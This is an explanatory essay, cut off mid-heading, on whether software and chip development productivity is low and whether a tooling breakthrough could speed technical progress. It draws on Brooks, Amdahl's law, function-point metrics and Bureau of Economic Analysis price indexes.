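# Low productivity in software and chip development, and whether a breakthrough would speed up technical progress

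## The claim of 1998 and the terms needed to judge it

In July 1998, Dan Clemmensen wrote in *Re: The Singularity* that "software and hardware development productivity is horrible" and that "a breakthrough is not unreasonable." He was answering Bryan Moss on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would help humans overcome their biological limits. The two disagreed about whether computers that help engineers build better computers would cause a sudden surge in technical progress, which people on the list called the Singularity.

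Development productivity is the amount of working software or circuitry engineers produce for their effort. It affects the pace of progress because engineers use each generation of computers and programs to build the next generation of computers. Moss took this loop as a reason to expect no sudden change in the trend, since computers already did a great deal to improve computers. Clemmensen answered that this help was recent and that engineers' productivity was still low, which left plenty of room for improvement.

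Neither of them offered a measurement. When Moss (1998), replying under the same subject line, asked where a breakthrough might come from, Clemmensen answered on 8 July 1998 with the address of his own web page. The one numerical estimate in the exchange concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Clemmensen reckoned that 20 more years of it would multiply several measures of computing capability by a million. That would take about twenty doublings, so he was assuming one every year. A doubling every 18 months would give a factor of about 10,000, and one every two years only about 1,000. His estimate concerns what chips can do, not how many engineer-hours it takes to develop a chip or a program, so the evidence on productivity has to come from elsewhere.

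Judging Clemmensen's claim also means asking whether productivity is low, whether a breakthrough is plausible, and whether a breakthrough would make capability, meaning what computer systems can do, rise fast. His claim depends on a yes to all three. In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), he had already called better development tools the most cost-effective way to bring the singularity closer, and in his message *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* (1998), he estimated that the transition itself would take days or weeks.

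But a yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Productivity might be low because the work is hard, as the computer scientist Fred Brooks had argued, in which case there may be no breakthrough to find. Or a tool might make engineers ten times as productive but barely increase capability, because a lack of factories or money was limiting progress. Moss also raised the possibility that software developers might need something like artificial intelligence just to keep software growing in complexity at its current rate. In that case, outsiders could miss a real breakthrough because the rate of growth would not change.

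### What "low" could mean

Clemmensen called productivity "horrible" but did not say what he was comparing it with. He might have meant that its level was low, with engineers producing much less per hour than they could, or that its growth was slow, with engineers producing little more per hour than they did ten years earlier. Or he might have meant that productivity grows more slowly than the underlying hardware improves, even if it grows fast by ordinary standards.

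Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose a team's output per hour rises by 4% a year while the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. After ten years the team produces 48% more per hour, which most industries would be glad of. The chip holds 32 times as many transistors. Relative to the hardware, productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 20, though the team never had a bad year. Almost any human activity looks dismal next to Moore's law, so a gap of this kind is weak evidence that engineers are doing something badly. (For chip designers the gap has a more practical meaning, since somebody has to decide what all those transistors do.)

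Each meaning needs its own kind of evidence. To show slow growth, one needs a series over many years in a unit that keeps its meaning, and to show a gap with hardware, one needs a second series for comparison. Clemmensen's remark that engineers were "still taking baby steps" suggests that he had the level in mind and was comparing existing tools with tools that nobody had built, which is impossible to measure directly. The nearest substitute is to compare people or tools on the same job. In *Understanding Software Productivity* (1995), a survey of earlier studies, Walt Scacchi noted that measurements of small programming jobs often differ by more than a factor of ten between people or programs, though big projects with large staffs even out some of this. That some programmers get far more done than others is a reason to think the typical level could be higher, but it is a poor guide to how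 much a tool could raise everyone's productivity.

### Counting what programmers produce

Allan Albrecht's *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, a draft guideline written at IBM in 1983, defined productivity as work-product divided by work-effort. The inverse of this ratio is the unit cost. Effort is easier to measure, in hours or work-years, although people disagree about whose hours to include. Work-product is harder because it requires deciding what counts as a unit of software.

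The oldest unit is the line of code. Lines are easy to count once a program exists, but a programmer who needs 200 lines for a job scores twice as well as one who does the same job in the same time with 100. Albrecht's alternative was the function point, which measures a program's size by what it does for its users. An analyst lists the program's inputs, outputs and inquiries, the files it keeps and the files it shares with other programs, then grades each item as simple, average or complex and gives it a weight. The analyst also scores 14 general characteristics, such as transaction rate and ease of installation, from 0 to 5. The total of these scores sets a multiplier between 0.65 and 1.35, which is applied to the weighted sum of the items.

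For example, a small program might let a clerk add a customer, look one up and print a monthly list, and keep one customer file. With the customary weights for items of average complexity, adding a customer (an input) counts 4, looking one up (an inquiry) 4, the list (an output) 5 and the file 10, for a total of 23. After the correction, the program has between 15 and 31 function points. The count does not depend on the programming language. IEEE's *Functional Size Measurement (FSM)*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, gives this independence as a main reason for using such measures.

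A comparison by the software consultant Capers Jones, in *The Mess of Software Metrics* (2014), shows what the choice of unit does. Jones took an imaginary application of 1,000 function points and worked out what it would cost in 79 languages. Here are two of them, C and the more compact Java:

| | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Function points | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lines of code | 128,000 | 53,330 |
| Total hours of work | 26,273 | 12,697 |
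| Lines per month | 643 | 554 |
| Function points per month | 5.02 | 10.40 |

Moving from C to Java halves the time the team needs to finish the same application. Its productivity doubles when measured in function points but falls by 14% when measured in lines of code. Counting lines is misleading because 3,000 of the hours go on requirements, design, documentation and management, which take just as long in either language. The Java version has fewer lines to spread those hours over, so the average time per line is higher.

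This result comes from arithmetic rather than observation. Jones's figures work out at the same coding pace in every language, 5.5 lines an hour, so a shorter program was bound to take less time. Lutz Prechelt's *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (2000) provides a check on that assumption. It compares 80 programs written to the same requirements, which were to turn telephone numbers into strings of dictionary words. The programs in C, C++ and Java were typically two to three times as long as those in the four scripting languages, and took a median of 10.0 hours to write, against 3.1. The scripting group therefore produced about the same number of lines per hour, but roughly three times as many function points per hour.

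The factor of three is probably too large. Students wrote the C, C++ and Java programs in a controlled experiment in 1997 and 1998, while the scripts came from volunteers on the internet who reported their own hours and had test data to work with. Prechelt also found that differences between programmers using the same language tended to be larger than differences between languages. His data also cast some doubt on Jones's conversion rates, which give Python and Java the same number of lines per function point. Even the longest script Prechelt collected was shorter than the average program in C, C++ or Java.

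Function points also have weaknesses. Several rival counting rules exist, and Jones pointed out that they give different totals, with no independent way to tell which is accurate. Scacchi objected that Albrecht had not explained where his weights came from, and doubted that the method suited software that does not revolve around business files and reports. The second objection matters here because the programs in Clemmensen's argument were development tools, not business software.

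Measured productivity also depends on which work is counted as effort. Jones estimates that the popular benchmark that counts only design, coding and unit testing covers about 30% of the work on a project. For the same project, a manager who uses it will report more than three times the productivity of a manager who counts everything. Scacchi concluded from the literature as a whole that "how and what you measure determines how much productivity improvement you see."

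Productivity is hard to judge from its level alone, as totals from IBM show. Albrecht reported that 17 IBM sites had measured 191 projects, totaling 137,000 function points, about 9 million lines of code and 830 work-years. That is 165 function points per work-year. If a work-year is about 1,565 hours, the figure Albrecht used for one person, each function point took nine and a half hours and the staff produced seven lines an hour. Those hours include design, testing and documentation, so the rate may not be as horrible as it sounds. We also can't tell from the totals how fast a better-equipped team would have done the same work.

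### How engineers make a chip

Hardware development has more stages, and the last is slow and expensive to repeat. A team first writes a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers then describe the logic in a language such as Verilog or VHDL, whose code looks like a program but represents circuits that all operate at once. Software translates this description into logic gates, tiny circuits that each compute one simple function such as AND. In the layout stage, the team decides where to put each gate on the silicon and where to run the wires between them. Verification, which checks that the design meets the specification, continues throughout these stages. Finally, a factory fabricates the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer, which takes weeks or months. A programmer who finds a bug after release can send out a correction, but a chip designer may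 have to pay for new production masks and wait for another run. Designers' productivity is usually measured in logic gates or transistors per designer-year. This measure has the same main fault as lines of code, because a design that uses more gates or transistors than it needs scores higher. It also leaves out the work of the process engineers who make transistors smaller, which drove the trend Clemmensen was extrapolating.

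### Amdahl's law

Suppose a tool makes programmers ten times as fast at writing code. How much sooner do they finish the project? The rule for working this out goes back to Gene Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), a paper about computer hardware, but it applies to any job with parts. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let a share s of it become m times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − s, and the improved part now takes s/m. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

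speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

If writing code is 30% of the work and a tool makes it ten times as fast, then s = 0.3, m = 10, and the overall speed-up is 1/0.73, or 1.37. A tool that wrote the code instantly would raise it only to 1/0.7, or 1.43. To finish a job ten times as fast, a team must speed up at least nine-tenths of it, however good the tool is.

Jones's move from C to Java follows the same rule. Coding takes 89% of the hours in C and goes 2.4 times faster in Java, so the formula gives the factor of two in the table. The overall gain then depends on s, which is hard to determine. In the Java version of that application, the hours outside the fixed 3,000 are 76% of the total, so a tool that eliminated them would make the team about four times as fast. Elsewhere in the same paper, Jones divided the work on a larger Java system into 40 activities, listing inspections and a dozen kinds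 of testing separately from coding. Coding in this narrow sense takes only 20% of the hours, and a tool that eliminated it alone would give that team a speed-up of 1.24. Anyone who claims a large gain from a coding tool should say which of these shares the tool affects. The share can also change, because code written faster but with more mistakes takes longer to test.

For Clemmensen's purpose the rule applies twice, because engineering is only part of what technical progress requires. Suppose a tenfold speed-up of the work done at the keyboard lets engineers do their whole job 1.37 times as fast, and engineering takes up half the time needed to bring out a more capable generation of machines. The next generation then arrives 1.16 times as fast, a gain of 16%. But the formula describes a single improvement to a fixed job, and Clemmensen expected each better tool to shorten the work of making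 the next one. Repeated gains of this kind could exceed any one-off speed-up, provided the parts left unchanged did not hold up every round.

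## Why programming resists large gains: the argument from 1968 to 1995

When Clemmensen wrote in 1998, software specialists had been arguing for thirty years about whether a breakthrough was possible, and the best-known argument was that it wasn't. In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee held a conference on software at Garmisch, Germany, with more than fifty participants from eleven countries. Some of them spoke of a "software crisis", because large programs were often late, over budget and full of faults. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the conference report, records the participants' disagreements at length. Kolence disliked the word "crisis", since payroll and sorting programs gave no such trouble. Fraser thought the industry was making great progress but demands on it were growing faster. Ross said, "There is no worse word than 'breakthrough' in discussing possible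 solutions." He was afraid that somebody powerful would believe in an easy solution.

The historian Thomas Haigh found in *Dijkstra's Crisis* (2010) that the phrase "software crisis" became common only after a 1972 lecture by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He also found that most of the participants at Garmisch were researchers who worked on compilers and operating systems, and that nobody in charge of ordinary business programming attended. Their pessimism is therefore evidence about the hardest programs of the day.

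### Brooks's law

By Haigh's count, OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, came up more often at Garmisch than any other program. Fred Brooks, who had managed its development, was not there. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, first published in 1975, Brooks (1995) estimated that OS/360 took 5,000 work-years between 1963 and 1966, with over 1,000 people at the peak. It was late, needed more memory than planned, and cost several times the estimate.

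Brooks attributed low output partly to what teams produce. Programmers who hear that industrial teams write 1,000 statements a year know that they could go much faster alone. But Brooks estimated that a program that strangers can run, test and repair takes three times as much work as one that only its author has to use. Making the program fit into a larger system triples the work again. By this rule of thumb, a team that wastes no time might still produce only a ninth as much code per hour as two friends in a garage.

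The rest of his explanation concerns team size. Brooks's law states that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, which takes time from people who already know the project, and somebody has to divide the work again. Some tasks, often including debugging, can't be divided because each step depends on the one before. A larger team also has more people to keep informed. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 lines of communication, one for each pair of people. A team of 5 has 10 lines, and a team of 50 has 1,225.

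Suppose each line of communication takes half an hour a week from both of the people on it, out of a 40-hour week. In a team of 5, each person loses 2 hours. In a team of 50, each person loses 24.5 hours, and the team has 775 hours left for other work. A team of 40 would have 820. Beyond about 40 people, hiring more reduces the team's total output. Real teams limit this loss by arranging the work so that most pairs never need to talk. Brooks had given every OS/360 programmer the whole project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. By 1995 he had accepted the opposite advice from the computer scientist David Parnas, that programmers should see only how one another's modules connect.

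In Brooks's example of a late project, three people have four months to do a job of 12 person-months, but the first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people to do in one month, so the project will miss its date anyway. On these figures alone, the five would finish 4.4 months after the start, while the original three would have needed 5 months. The extra people help a little, but they raise the total work from 15 person-months to 18. They would not help at all if redividing the job and testing the result took another three person-months, which Brooks thought likely.

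Later studies support this weaker version. Brooks reported in 1995 that in a simulation by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always make it later. Stutzke described a project that fell behind schedule, doubled its staff, and still met its original date. Brooks kept the law as a rough warning to managers.

Evidence from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is also mixed. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues studied a very large set of projects there in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) reports that they found individual productivity fell, on average, as teams grew. But *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another analysis, of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than team size, though this effect weakened in teams of more than ten.

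The result in Brooks's review that is most useful for judging the pace of progress comes from Barry Boehm's study of 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace. Boehm found that the cheapest schedule, in months, is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months. Hardly any project finished in less than three-quarters of that time, however many people worked on it. A job of 1,000 person-months would thus take about 25 months, and almost never less than 19. If a tool made everyone ten times as productive, the job would need only 100 person-months, and the formula would give 11.6 months, so the program would be finished only about twice as soon. This stretches the formula well beyond its purpose, since a new tool might change how schedules depend on effort. But it does show that making development cheaper is different from making it faster, and Clemmensen needed faster development.

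### Essential and accidental work

Brooks's law explains why large teams are inefficient, but it leaves open whether a better tool could help each programmer. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, but he expected many smaller innovations to add up to a tenfold gain. He also thought it unfair to judge software by the progress of hardware, since no technology other than computer hardware had ever improved its performance for the price a millionfold in 30 years.

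Brooks divided a programmer's work into two kinds. Essential work is deciding what data a program holds, how the data relate, and what steps the program carries out. Accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting them to run within the limits of a machine. Brooks took the word "accidental" from Aristotle, and it does not mean that the work happens by chance. He believed the essential work was the hard part because of four properties of software.

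- **Complexity.** Programmers merge parts that are alike into one subroutine, so the parts that remain all differ. A program twice as large therefore has more kinds of parts, and the ways they can affect one another grow faster than its size.
- **Conformity.** A payroll program has to follow tax rules, company policies and the file formats of banks. People made these rules at different times for their own reasons, and no redesign of the program can simplify them.
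- **Changeability.** Users of a successful program ask for new functions, and the program usually outlives the machine it first ran on. Software is easier to alter than a building, so people ask for alterations more often.
- **Invisibility.** An architect can see a mistake in a floor plan. A program has no natural shape to draw, and needs several overlapping diagrams for its flow of control, its data and its timing.

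The difficulty of representing software in drawings does not apply to hardware. Brooks pointed out that a chip is layered and nearly flat, and its geometry reflects what it is, so drawings help chip designers far more than they help programmers.

He then argued that the largest past gains had all come from removing accidental work. High-level languages, which let programmers write operations and data types instead of instructions for a particular machine, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most estimates. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once and get answers immediately, so programmers no longer forgot the details of their work while waiting for a job to run. Unified environments such as Unix gave programs common file formats and libraries, so one program could use another's output. Brooks thought these gains had limits. For example, once a computer responds within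 about a tenth of a second, people don't notice further improvements in speed.

Brooks expected less from the candidates of 1986. Ada, a new language that the industry had high hopes for, was another high-level language, and the move from machine code to high-level languages had already brought the largest gain. He was more hopeful about object-oriented programming, which builds programs from units that combine data with the operations allowed on them, but it too only made designs easier to express. Proving programs correct took so much work that few people had done it for a substantial program. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and Brooks thought the hardest part was getting the specification right. He expected limited gains from faster workstations because programmers already spent most of their day thinking.

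Brooks expected no breakthrough from artificial intelligence either. The methods for recognizing speech had little in common with those for recognizing images, and he could not see how either would help programmers much. He had some hope for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, because they could pass the experience of the best programmers on to beginners. He agreed with Parnas that "automatic programming", which means generating a program from a statement of the problem, had always been a glamorous name for using a higher-level language. Somebody usually has to specify the method of solution as well as the problem. The exceptions were jobs such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and the program generator can choose from a library of known methods.

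The argument against large gains from AI assumes that a tool helps programmers express decisions they have already made. A tool that made good decisions about what to build would be doing essential work, so the argument would not apply to it. Whether AI agents do this has to be judged from the evidence since 2022, though *The Specification Paradox* (2026) still assigns most of that work to people.

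### The nine-tenths condition

The argument rests on Amdahl's law. If accidental work is a share s of the total and a tool removes all of it, the job goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A tenfold gain therefore requires s to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near that. The table gives the overall speed-up for several values of s, both when a tool removes all the accidental work and when, more realistically, it cuts that work to a tenth.

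| Accidental share of the work | Speed-up if the accidental work takes a tenth of the time | Speed-up if it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Even if 95% of the work is accidental, a tool has to make that work 19 times as fast before the whole job goes ten times as fast. The ceiling is also very sensitive to the accidental share when that share is high. Someone who estimates the share at 90% when it is really 95% will put the ceiling at 10 instead of 20. Raising the share from 45% to 50% only moves the ceiling from 1.8 to 2.

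Brooks's own scheduling rule implies an even smaller gain from a tool that speeds up only coding. He allowed a third of a project for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing, so instant coding would make the project 1.2 times as fast. But some accidental work falls under testing, which finds both slips of expression, such as a reference to the wrong place in memory, and mistakes in the design. The accidental share of a project is therefore hard to work out from a timesheet.

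### Brooks's review in 1995

Nine years into the decade, Brooks judged that his prediction was safe. Many people had written to him claiming to have invented a silver bullet, but he saw none of the dramatic effects they had promised. His evidence was mostly the opinion of other experts. Capers Jones believed that structured methods had tripled the productivity of programmers using the business language COBOL over ten years. The consultant Ed Yourdon saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Another consultant, Tom DeMarco, had not seen any organization achieve a tenfold gain. Brooks conceded that his hope of a tenfold gain from all the innovations together now looked too optimistic.

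He also restated the dispute as a factual question about how much of the work was accidental. It was his opinion, "and that is all", that the share had fallen to about half or less. Nobody who had written to him or published a reply had put it as high as nine-tenths. He knew of two measurements of something similar. One put the work of specifying requirements at about 80% intellectual and 20% clerical, and the other gave much the same split for maintaining existing programs. If clerical work were the only accidental work, removing it would speed up these tasks by a factor of just 1.25. But intellectual work can be accidental too, since hunting for a memory error takes a lot of thought and Brooks counted such errors as accidental. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to measure the accidental share for a whole project.

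Brooks did think that programmers could reduce essential work, and his favorite way was to buy software instead of building it. In 1986 he pointed out that a $100,000 package cost about as much as one programmer-year, and that if n customers use a program, its developers are in effect n times as productive. He also called the growth of the mass market for software the most profound long-run trend in software engineering. In 1995 he thought that judgment had proved correct, but admitted that he had underestimated how far customers could adapt packages to their needs. He now wanted programmers to use whole packages, such as databases and spreadsheets, as components of larger systems. Programmers don't have to design the inside of a package they buy, so this removes some of the essential work too.

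None of this would show up in function points per hour, which count a program once however many people use it. It also helps Clemmensen less than it helps a company that needs a payroll system. Selling a million copies of a design tool does not produce a better one, although engineers building the next tool can save effort by buying the ordinary parts.

Reuse within organizations had gone more slowly than Brooks expected. Jones estimated that experienced programmers took about 30% of their code from private libraries, while companies were aiming for 75%. One obstacle was the effort of making a component reusable, which Yourdon put at twice that of writing it for a single use, and Brooks at three times. At Brooks's figure, a component saves effort only from its fourth use, not counting the work of finding it and learning to use it. That work added to the effort because some libraries had more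 than 3,000 classes (ready-made types of object), many with 10 to 20 settings to specify. Reuse worked best in mathematical software, where a routine is hard to write but easy to describe in a line of standard notation.

### Luu's objection

In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the programmer Dan Luu disputed the estimate of how much programming work is accidental. He argued that nobody could have known this share in 1986 or 1995, because the people estimating it considered only jobs that were practical with the tools they had. Nobody attempted jobs that involved too much accidental work, so the estimate left them out.

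One of Luu's examples is a query on about 100 petabytes of records of a company's software performance. It used roughly a year of one processor's time and finished in minutes. By Luu's calculation, matching that in 1986 would have taken about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and one source puts the number of Cray-2s ever made at 27. Even with modern tools, Luu spent nearly all the effort on the quirks of the query system and the plotting library, and put the essential part below 1%. If that is right, removing the rest would cut the effort for this job by a further factor of more than 100.

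Luu also listed tools that Brooks had missed or dismissed. Around 1999 some 1,400 developers were working on Microsoft's Windows 2000. Their version control system, which tracked changes to shared code, could not handle separate branches of such a large program, so people copied all of the code and merged the copies by hand. On a good day they could merge 100 changes, or about one per developer every three weeks. Luu thinks that better version control, better testing tools and faster machines could easily have made such a team ten times as fast. Of these, testing matters most to Brooks's argument, because he had counted testing a program's design as part of the essential work. The only new testing aid he discussed in 1986 was an expert system that would give advice. Programmers have since acquired tools that feed a program many random inputs, or search its code for likely errors without running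 it.

These examples are strong evidence against the claim that accidental work was "about half or less" of the total in 1995. If it had been half, all the later tools that only removed accidental work could not together have doubled productivity, and Luu names several that plausibly did so alone. The examples are weaker evidence against the 1986 prediction, which covered only a single development within one decade. Luu replies that this prediction is empty because nobody can say what counts as a single development, and that it makes no difference to a programmer whether a tenfold gain comes from one tool or two. The reply is fair about what programmers should hope for, but Brooks was answering people who announce breakthroughs, and they usually have one invention in mind.

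The figures also come from one person's memory of a few jobs and guesses about how long those jobs would have taken in 1986. Data analysis may be an unusually favorable case, because the analyst knows what to ask and the hard part is getting the answer. A team writing hospital software has to find out what doctors, insurers and the law require, and a faster query system does little to help with that.

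Luu's stronger objection is that the boundary between essential and accidental work moves with the tools. Brooks accepted that buying a component could reduce essential work, but held that a better language could reduce only accidental work. Yet a routine for searching text saves the programmer the same effort whether it comes in a separate library or as part of the language. A programmer in 2020 might expect the language to handle work that a programmer in 1986 regarded as part of the problem.

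The arithmetic still holds. A tool that removes part of a job cannot save more time than that part took, and Luu's hundredfold ceiling comes from the same formula as Brooks's twofold one. They disagree about the share of work that is accidental, which depends on the job and the tools already in use, and has to be found by observation. The formula can also be used to estimate that share from a measured gain. If a tool makes a whole job g times as fast and leaves the essential work unchanged, then at least 1 − 1/g of the old work was accidental. The fivefold gain that Brooks credited to high-level languages therefore implies that at least 80% of programming in machine code was accidental. This gives a minimum for the accidental share before the tool was introduced, but no maximum for the share that remains.

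## What the software measurements showed, from the 1980s to 2022

Two sets of figures on programmers' output were available to check Clemmensen's remark in July 1998, and both had recently fallen steeply. Howard Rubin, who surveyed companies for his Worldwide Benchmark reports, found that lines of code per professional fell by 49% from 1994 to 1995 and by another 19% the next year, or 59% in all. The Airlie Council of the US Department of Defense asked Lawrence and Douglas Putnam whether their firm, Quantitative Software Management (QSM), had seen anything similar in its database of software projects. According to QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, a column from the late 1990s, the database also showed a drop, with lines of code per person-month on business systems falling by 19% and then by 26%, or 40% in all. Both records had shown rising productivity for many years before that.

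If Rubin's figures held for the whole industry, ten programmers in 1996 wrote about as much code as four had written two years earlier. That is hard to believe, especially since he relied on questionnaires that companies chose to return, and each company could define and collect its figures in its own way. If a different set of companies answers each year, the average can fall without any company having slowed down. QSM collected data project by project from clients it had known for years and checked each entry for plausibility, so its figures are probably more consistent. But it did not think its clients were typical either, since most software organizations kept no such records.

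QSM considered several explanations for the falls. They might be chance, since earlier bad years had soon given way to good ones. Outside events might have caused them, such as a staff shortage that left projects short-handed or made them hire weaker programmers. Projects might also have grown larger, and so more complex, but QSM ruled this out because average size had hardly changed in five years. The average project did take much more effort in 1996 than in 1995, but this hardly explains the fall, because spending more hours on the same amount of code is lower productivity by definition. QSM thought that outside events, such as the staff shortage, had probably raised the effort, but it did not investigate them.

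Programmers might also have written less code because they were taking more care. QSM tracked how long a new system ran, on average, before a defect appeared in its first month of use. This time rose from about six days in earlier years to about nine in 1994–96, but it dropped by 27% in 1996, so quality and output fell together that year. Companies may also have been moving to more compact languages, which need fewer lines, but this could account for only a small part of a 40% fall. On Jones's figures, a complete switch from C to Java cuts lines per month by only 14%.

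### Counting time as well as effort

Lines per person-month take no account of how long a project lasts. QSM preferred a measure that does, which it called process productivity:

process productivity = size / (effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3))

The large exponent on time reflects QSM's view that the schedule greatly affects how much work a project takes. Two invented projects illustrate this effect. Both produce a 40,000-line program, one with about 16 people and the other with 4.

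| | Large team | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (person-months) | 125 | 64 |
| Time (months) | 8 | 16 |
| Lines per person-month | 320 | 625 |
| Process productivity | 500 | 248 |

For the large team, the cube root of 125 is 5 and 8^(4/3) is 16, so the divisor is 80. For the small team, the divisor is about 161. The small team looks almost twice as productive by the usual measure, but half as productive by QSM's. A manager paying the wages would prefer the small team, but someone waiting to use the program to build the next one would prefer the large team. Clemmensen's argument was about that kind of waiting.

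The formula also implies that, if size and process productivity stay fixed, effort varies with 1/time^4. Cutting the schedule by a tenth raises effort by 52%, and cutting it by a quarter more than triples the effort. This fits Boehm's finding that hardly any project finished in less than three-quarters of the usual time.

Process productivity, QSM's preferred measure, looks less alarming in the mid-1990s. QSM's index of it was roughly flat over the last five years of the record, except for a peak in 1995. It rose that year, while lines per person-month fell by 19%, and then fell by 24% from the peak in 1996. QSM combined the various figures and concluded that productivity had dropped by about a third in two years, although process productivity fell in only one of them.

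The same column reports that, among organizations that develop business systems, one that is one standard deviation above the mean has ten times the process productivity of one that is one standard deviation below it. On a normal curve, about a sixth of organizations lie beyond each of these points, so the comparison does not depend on a few outliers. If schedules follow Boehm's cube-root rule, process productivity varies with size/effort^(7/9), so the weaker organization needs about 19 times the effort, in hours, for a program of the same size. Some of this difference must come from harder jobs and stricter customers. Even so, it is the best evidence from the 1990s that many teams were working far below what existing tools allowed.

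### The "software gap" of 1999

The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, a panel of computer scientists and executives, was as pessimistic as Clemmensen. In *Information Technology Research* (1999), it found that "demand for software far exceeds the Nation's ability to produce it." The committee blamed what it called the software gap on growing demand, more complex systems, labor shortages, uneven skills and a lack of good methods. It expected demand to keep accelerating because better hardware creates demand for more software.

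The committee gave no measurement of productivity in support. It cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics employment outlook for its claim that the country was training too few programmers. It also quoted the Standish Group, a market research firm, which reported that 73% of software projects were late, well over budget, canceled or outright failures. The committee estimated that computer hardware performance had improved by at least eight orders of magnitude in 40 years, or a doubling about every 18 months. It said software development had not kept pace, but gave no figure for its improvement. Farber, Garcia-Molina and colleagues' *Software Research*, the slides from the committee's software panel, has only one table, which shows the extra funding the panel wanted, rising from $112 million in fiscal 2000 to $540 million in 2004.

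None of this shows how much programmers produced per hour. A project is late relative to an estimate, which may have been unrealistic. A gap between demand and supply can widen while productivity is rising, as Fraser had argued at Garmisch 30 years before. The Advisory Committee had eminent members, so its finding is good evidence of what experts believed in 1999, but as a measurement it adds almost nothing to Rubin's and QSM's figures.

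### How statisticians priced a program

In October 1999 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the figures for gross domestic product, began to count software as investment. It needed a price index to separate growth in the amount of software from changes in its price. This gave its economists a reason to measure programmers' productivity, because the cost of a unit of software is the cost of an hour's work divided by what a programmer produces in that hour. If hourly costs and output per hour both rise by 4%, the unit cost stays the same.

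Software that a company writes for its own use has no market price. According to *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (Parker and Grimm, 2000), the BEA instead estimated a price by averaging the pay of programmers and systems analysts with the cost of the other things they used, assuming that their productivity never changed. The resulting price for businesses rose by 4.1% a year from 1959 to 1998. The BEA estimated spending by counting programmers and analysts, assuming that they spent half their time on new software, and multiplying by pay and overheads. Dividing this spending by an index of pay and overheads gives, in effect, the hours worked, so measured output doubles when companies hire twice as many programmers but does not rise when better tools let the same programmers write more software.

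The BEA calculated its price index for custom software, which a contractor writes for one customer, by giving a weight of 75% to the index for in-house software and 25% to the index for packages sold to many customers. Parker and Grimm wrote that the weights "are selected arbitrarily." From 1992 to 1998, in-house prices rose by 2.0% a year and package prices fell by 6.8% a year, so the weighted average fell by 0.2% a year, the figure the BEA published for custom software. The apparent gain in contractors' productivity therefore came from package prices, which Parker and Grimm thought had fallen because publishers were selling many more copies. In-house and custom software together made up 74% of the $159 billion that businesses and government invested in software in 1998.

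The BEA's economists treated zero productivity growth as an assumption rather than a finding. In *Estimation of Software in the U.S. National Accounts*, Moylan hoped to replace it in 2003 with price measures that allowed for rising productivity. *Information-Processing Equipment and Software in the National Accounts* (Grimm, Moulton and Wasshausen, 2005) records the economist Dale Jorgenson's complaint that indexes built on programmers' wages gave a distorted picture. But the BEA's trial of function points failed because it lacked prices and enough projects, and because staff doubted that function points captured quality. The 2003 revision therefore extended the 75:25 mixture to in-house software, according to *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021). The index then included some productivity growth, but that growth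 was still taken from packaged software.

The BEA then paid for a more thorough study, Q/P Management Group's *Price Indexes for Custom and Own-Account Software* (2006), which analyzed more than 5,000 US projects from the consultants' own database. It found that function points per hour fell by nearly 8% a year from 1993 to 2003, a total drop of more than half. The consultants attributed much of the decline to higher quality standards. They argued that after 2000, companies outsourced more work under contracts that demanded very reliable software, and adopted development processes that required more documentation.

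The sample also changed a lot, because it consisted of whichever companies had hired the consultants. Financial firms dominated in the 1990s and telecommunications firms after 2000, and between 1999 and 2001 the sample went from mostly in-house projects to mostly outsourced ones. To make the years comparable, the consultants tried to match projects by type, platform and industry group, but they found matches for only about half.

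They also used regression to separate changes in price over time from the effects of a project's size, industry and other features. In their basic model, prices rose 11.7% a year when one equation covered the whole period. With the same data, prices fell 19.4% a year when they fitted a separate equation to each pair of neighboring years and linked the results. Neither figure is good evidence about productivity, because the consultants held function points per hour constant and calculated most prices as hours times an hourly rate. Their regressions therefore removed much of the change that would interest Clemmensen.

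Strassner and Wasshausen described a later trial at the BEA that covered more than 8,000 projects from 2006 to 2013. The preliminary price indexes fell by between 10% and 25% a year, while the official index rose by about 1%. They stressed that these results were volatile. Fleming (2024) used a model of the economy instead of project data and also concluded that official figures had missed part of the fall in software prices. He estimated the error at 4.4 percentage points over 2015 to 2021.

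The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' official price index for custom software fell slowly, from 109.5 in 1985 to 89.2 in 2022, a drop of 19% in 37 years. Because so much of its past change was assumed or taken from other data, the index is poor evidence for either stagnation or progress.

### What happened in Finland

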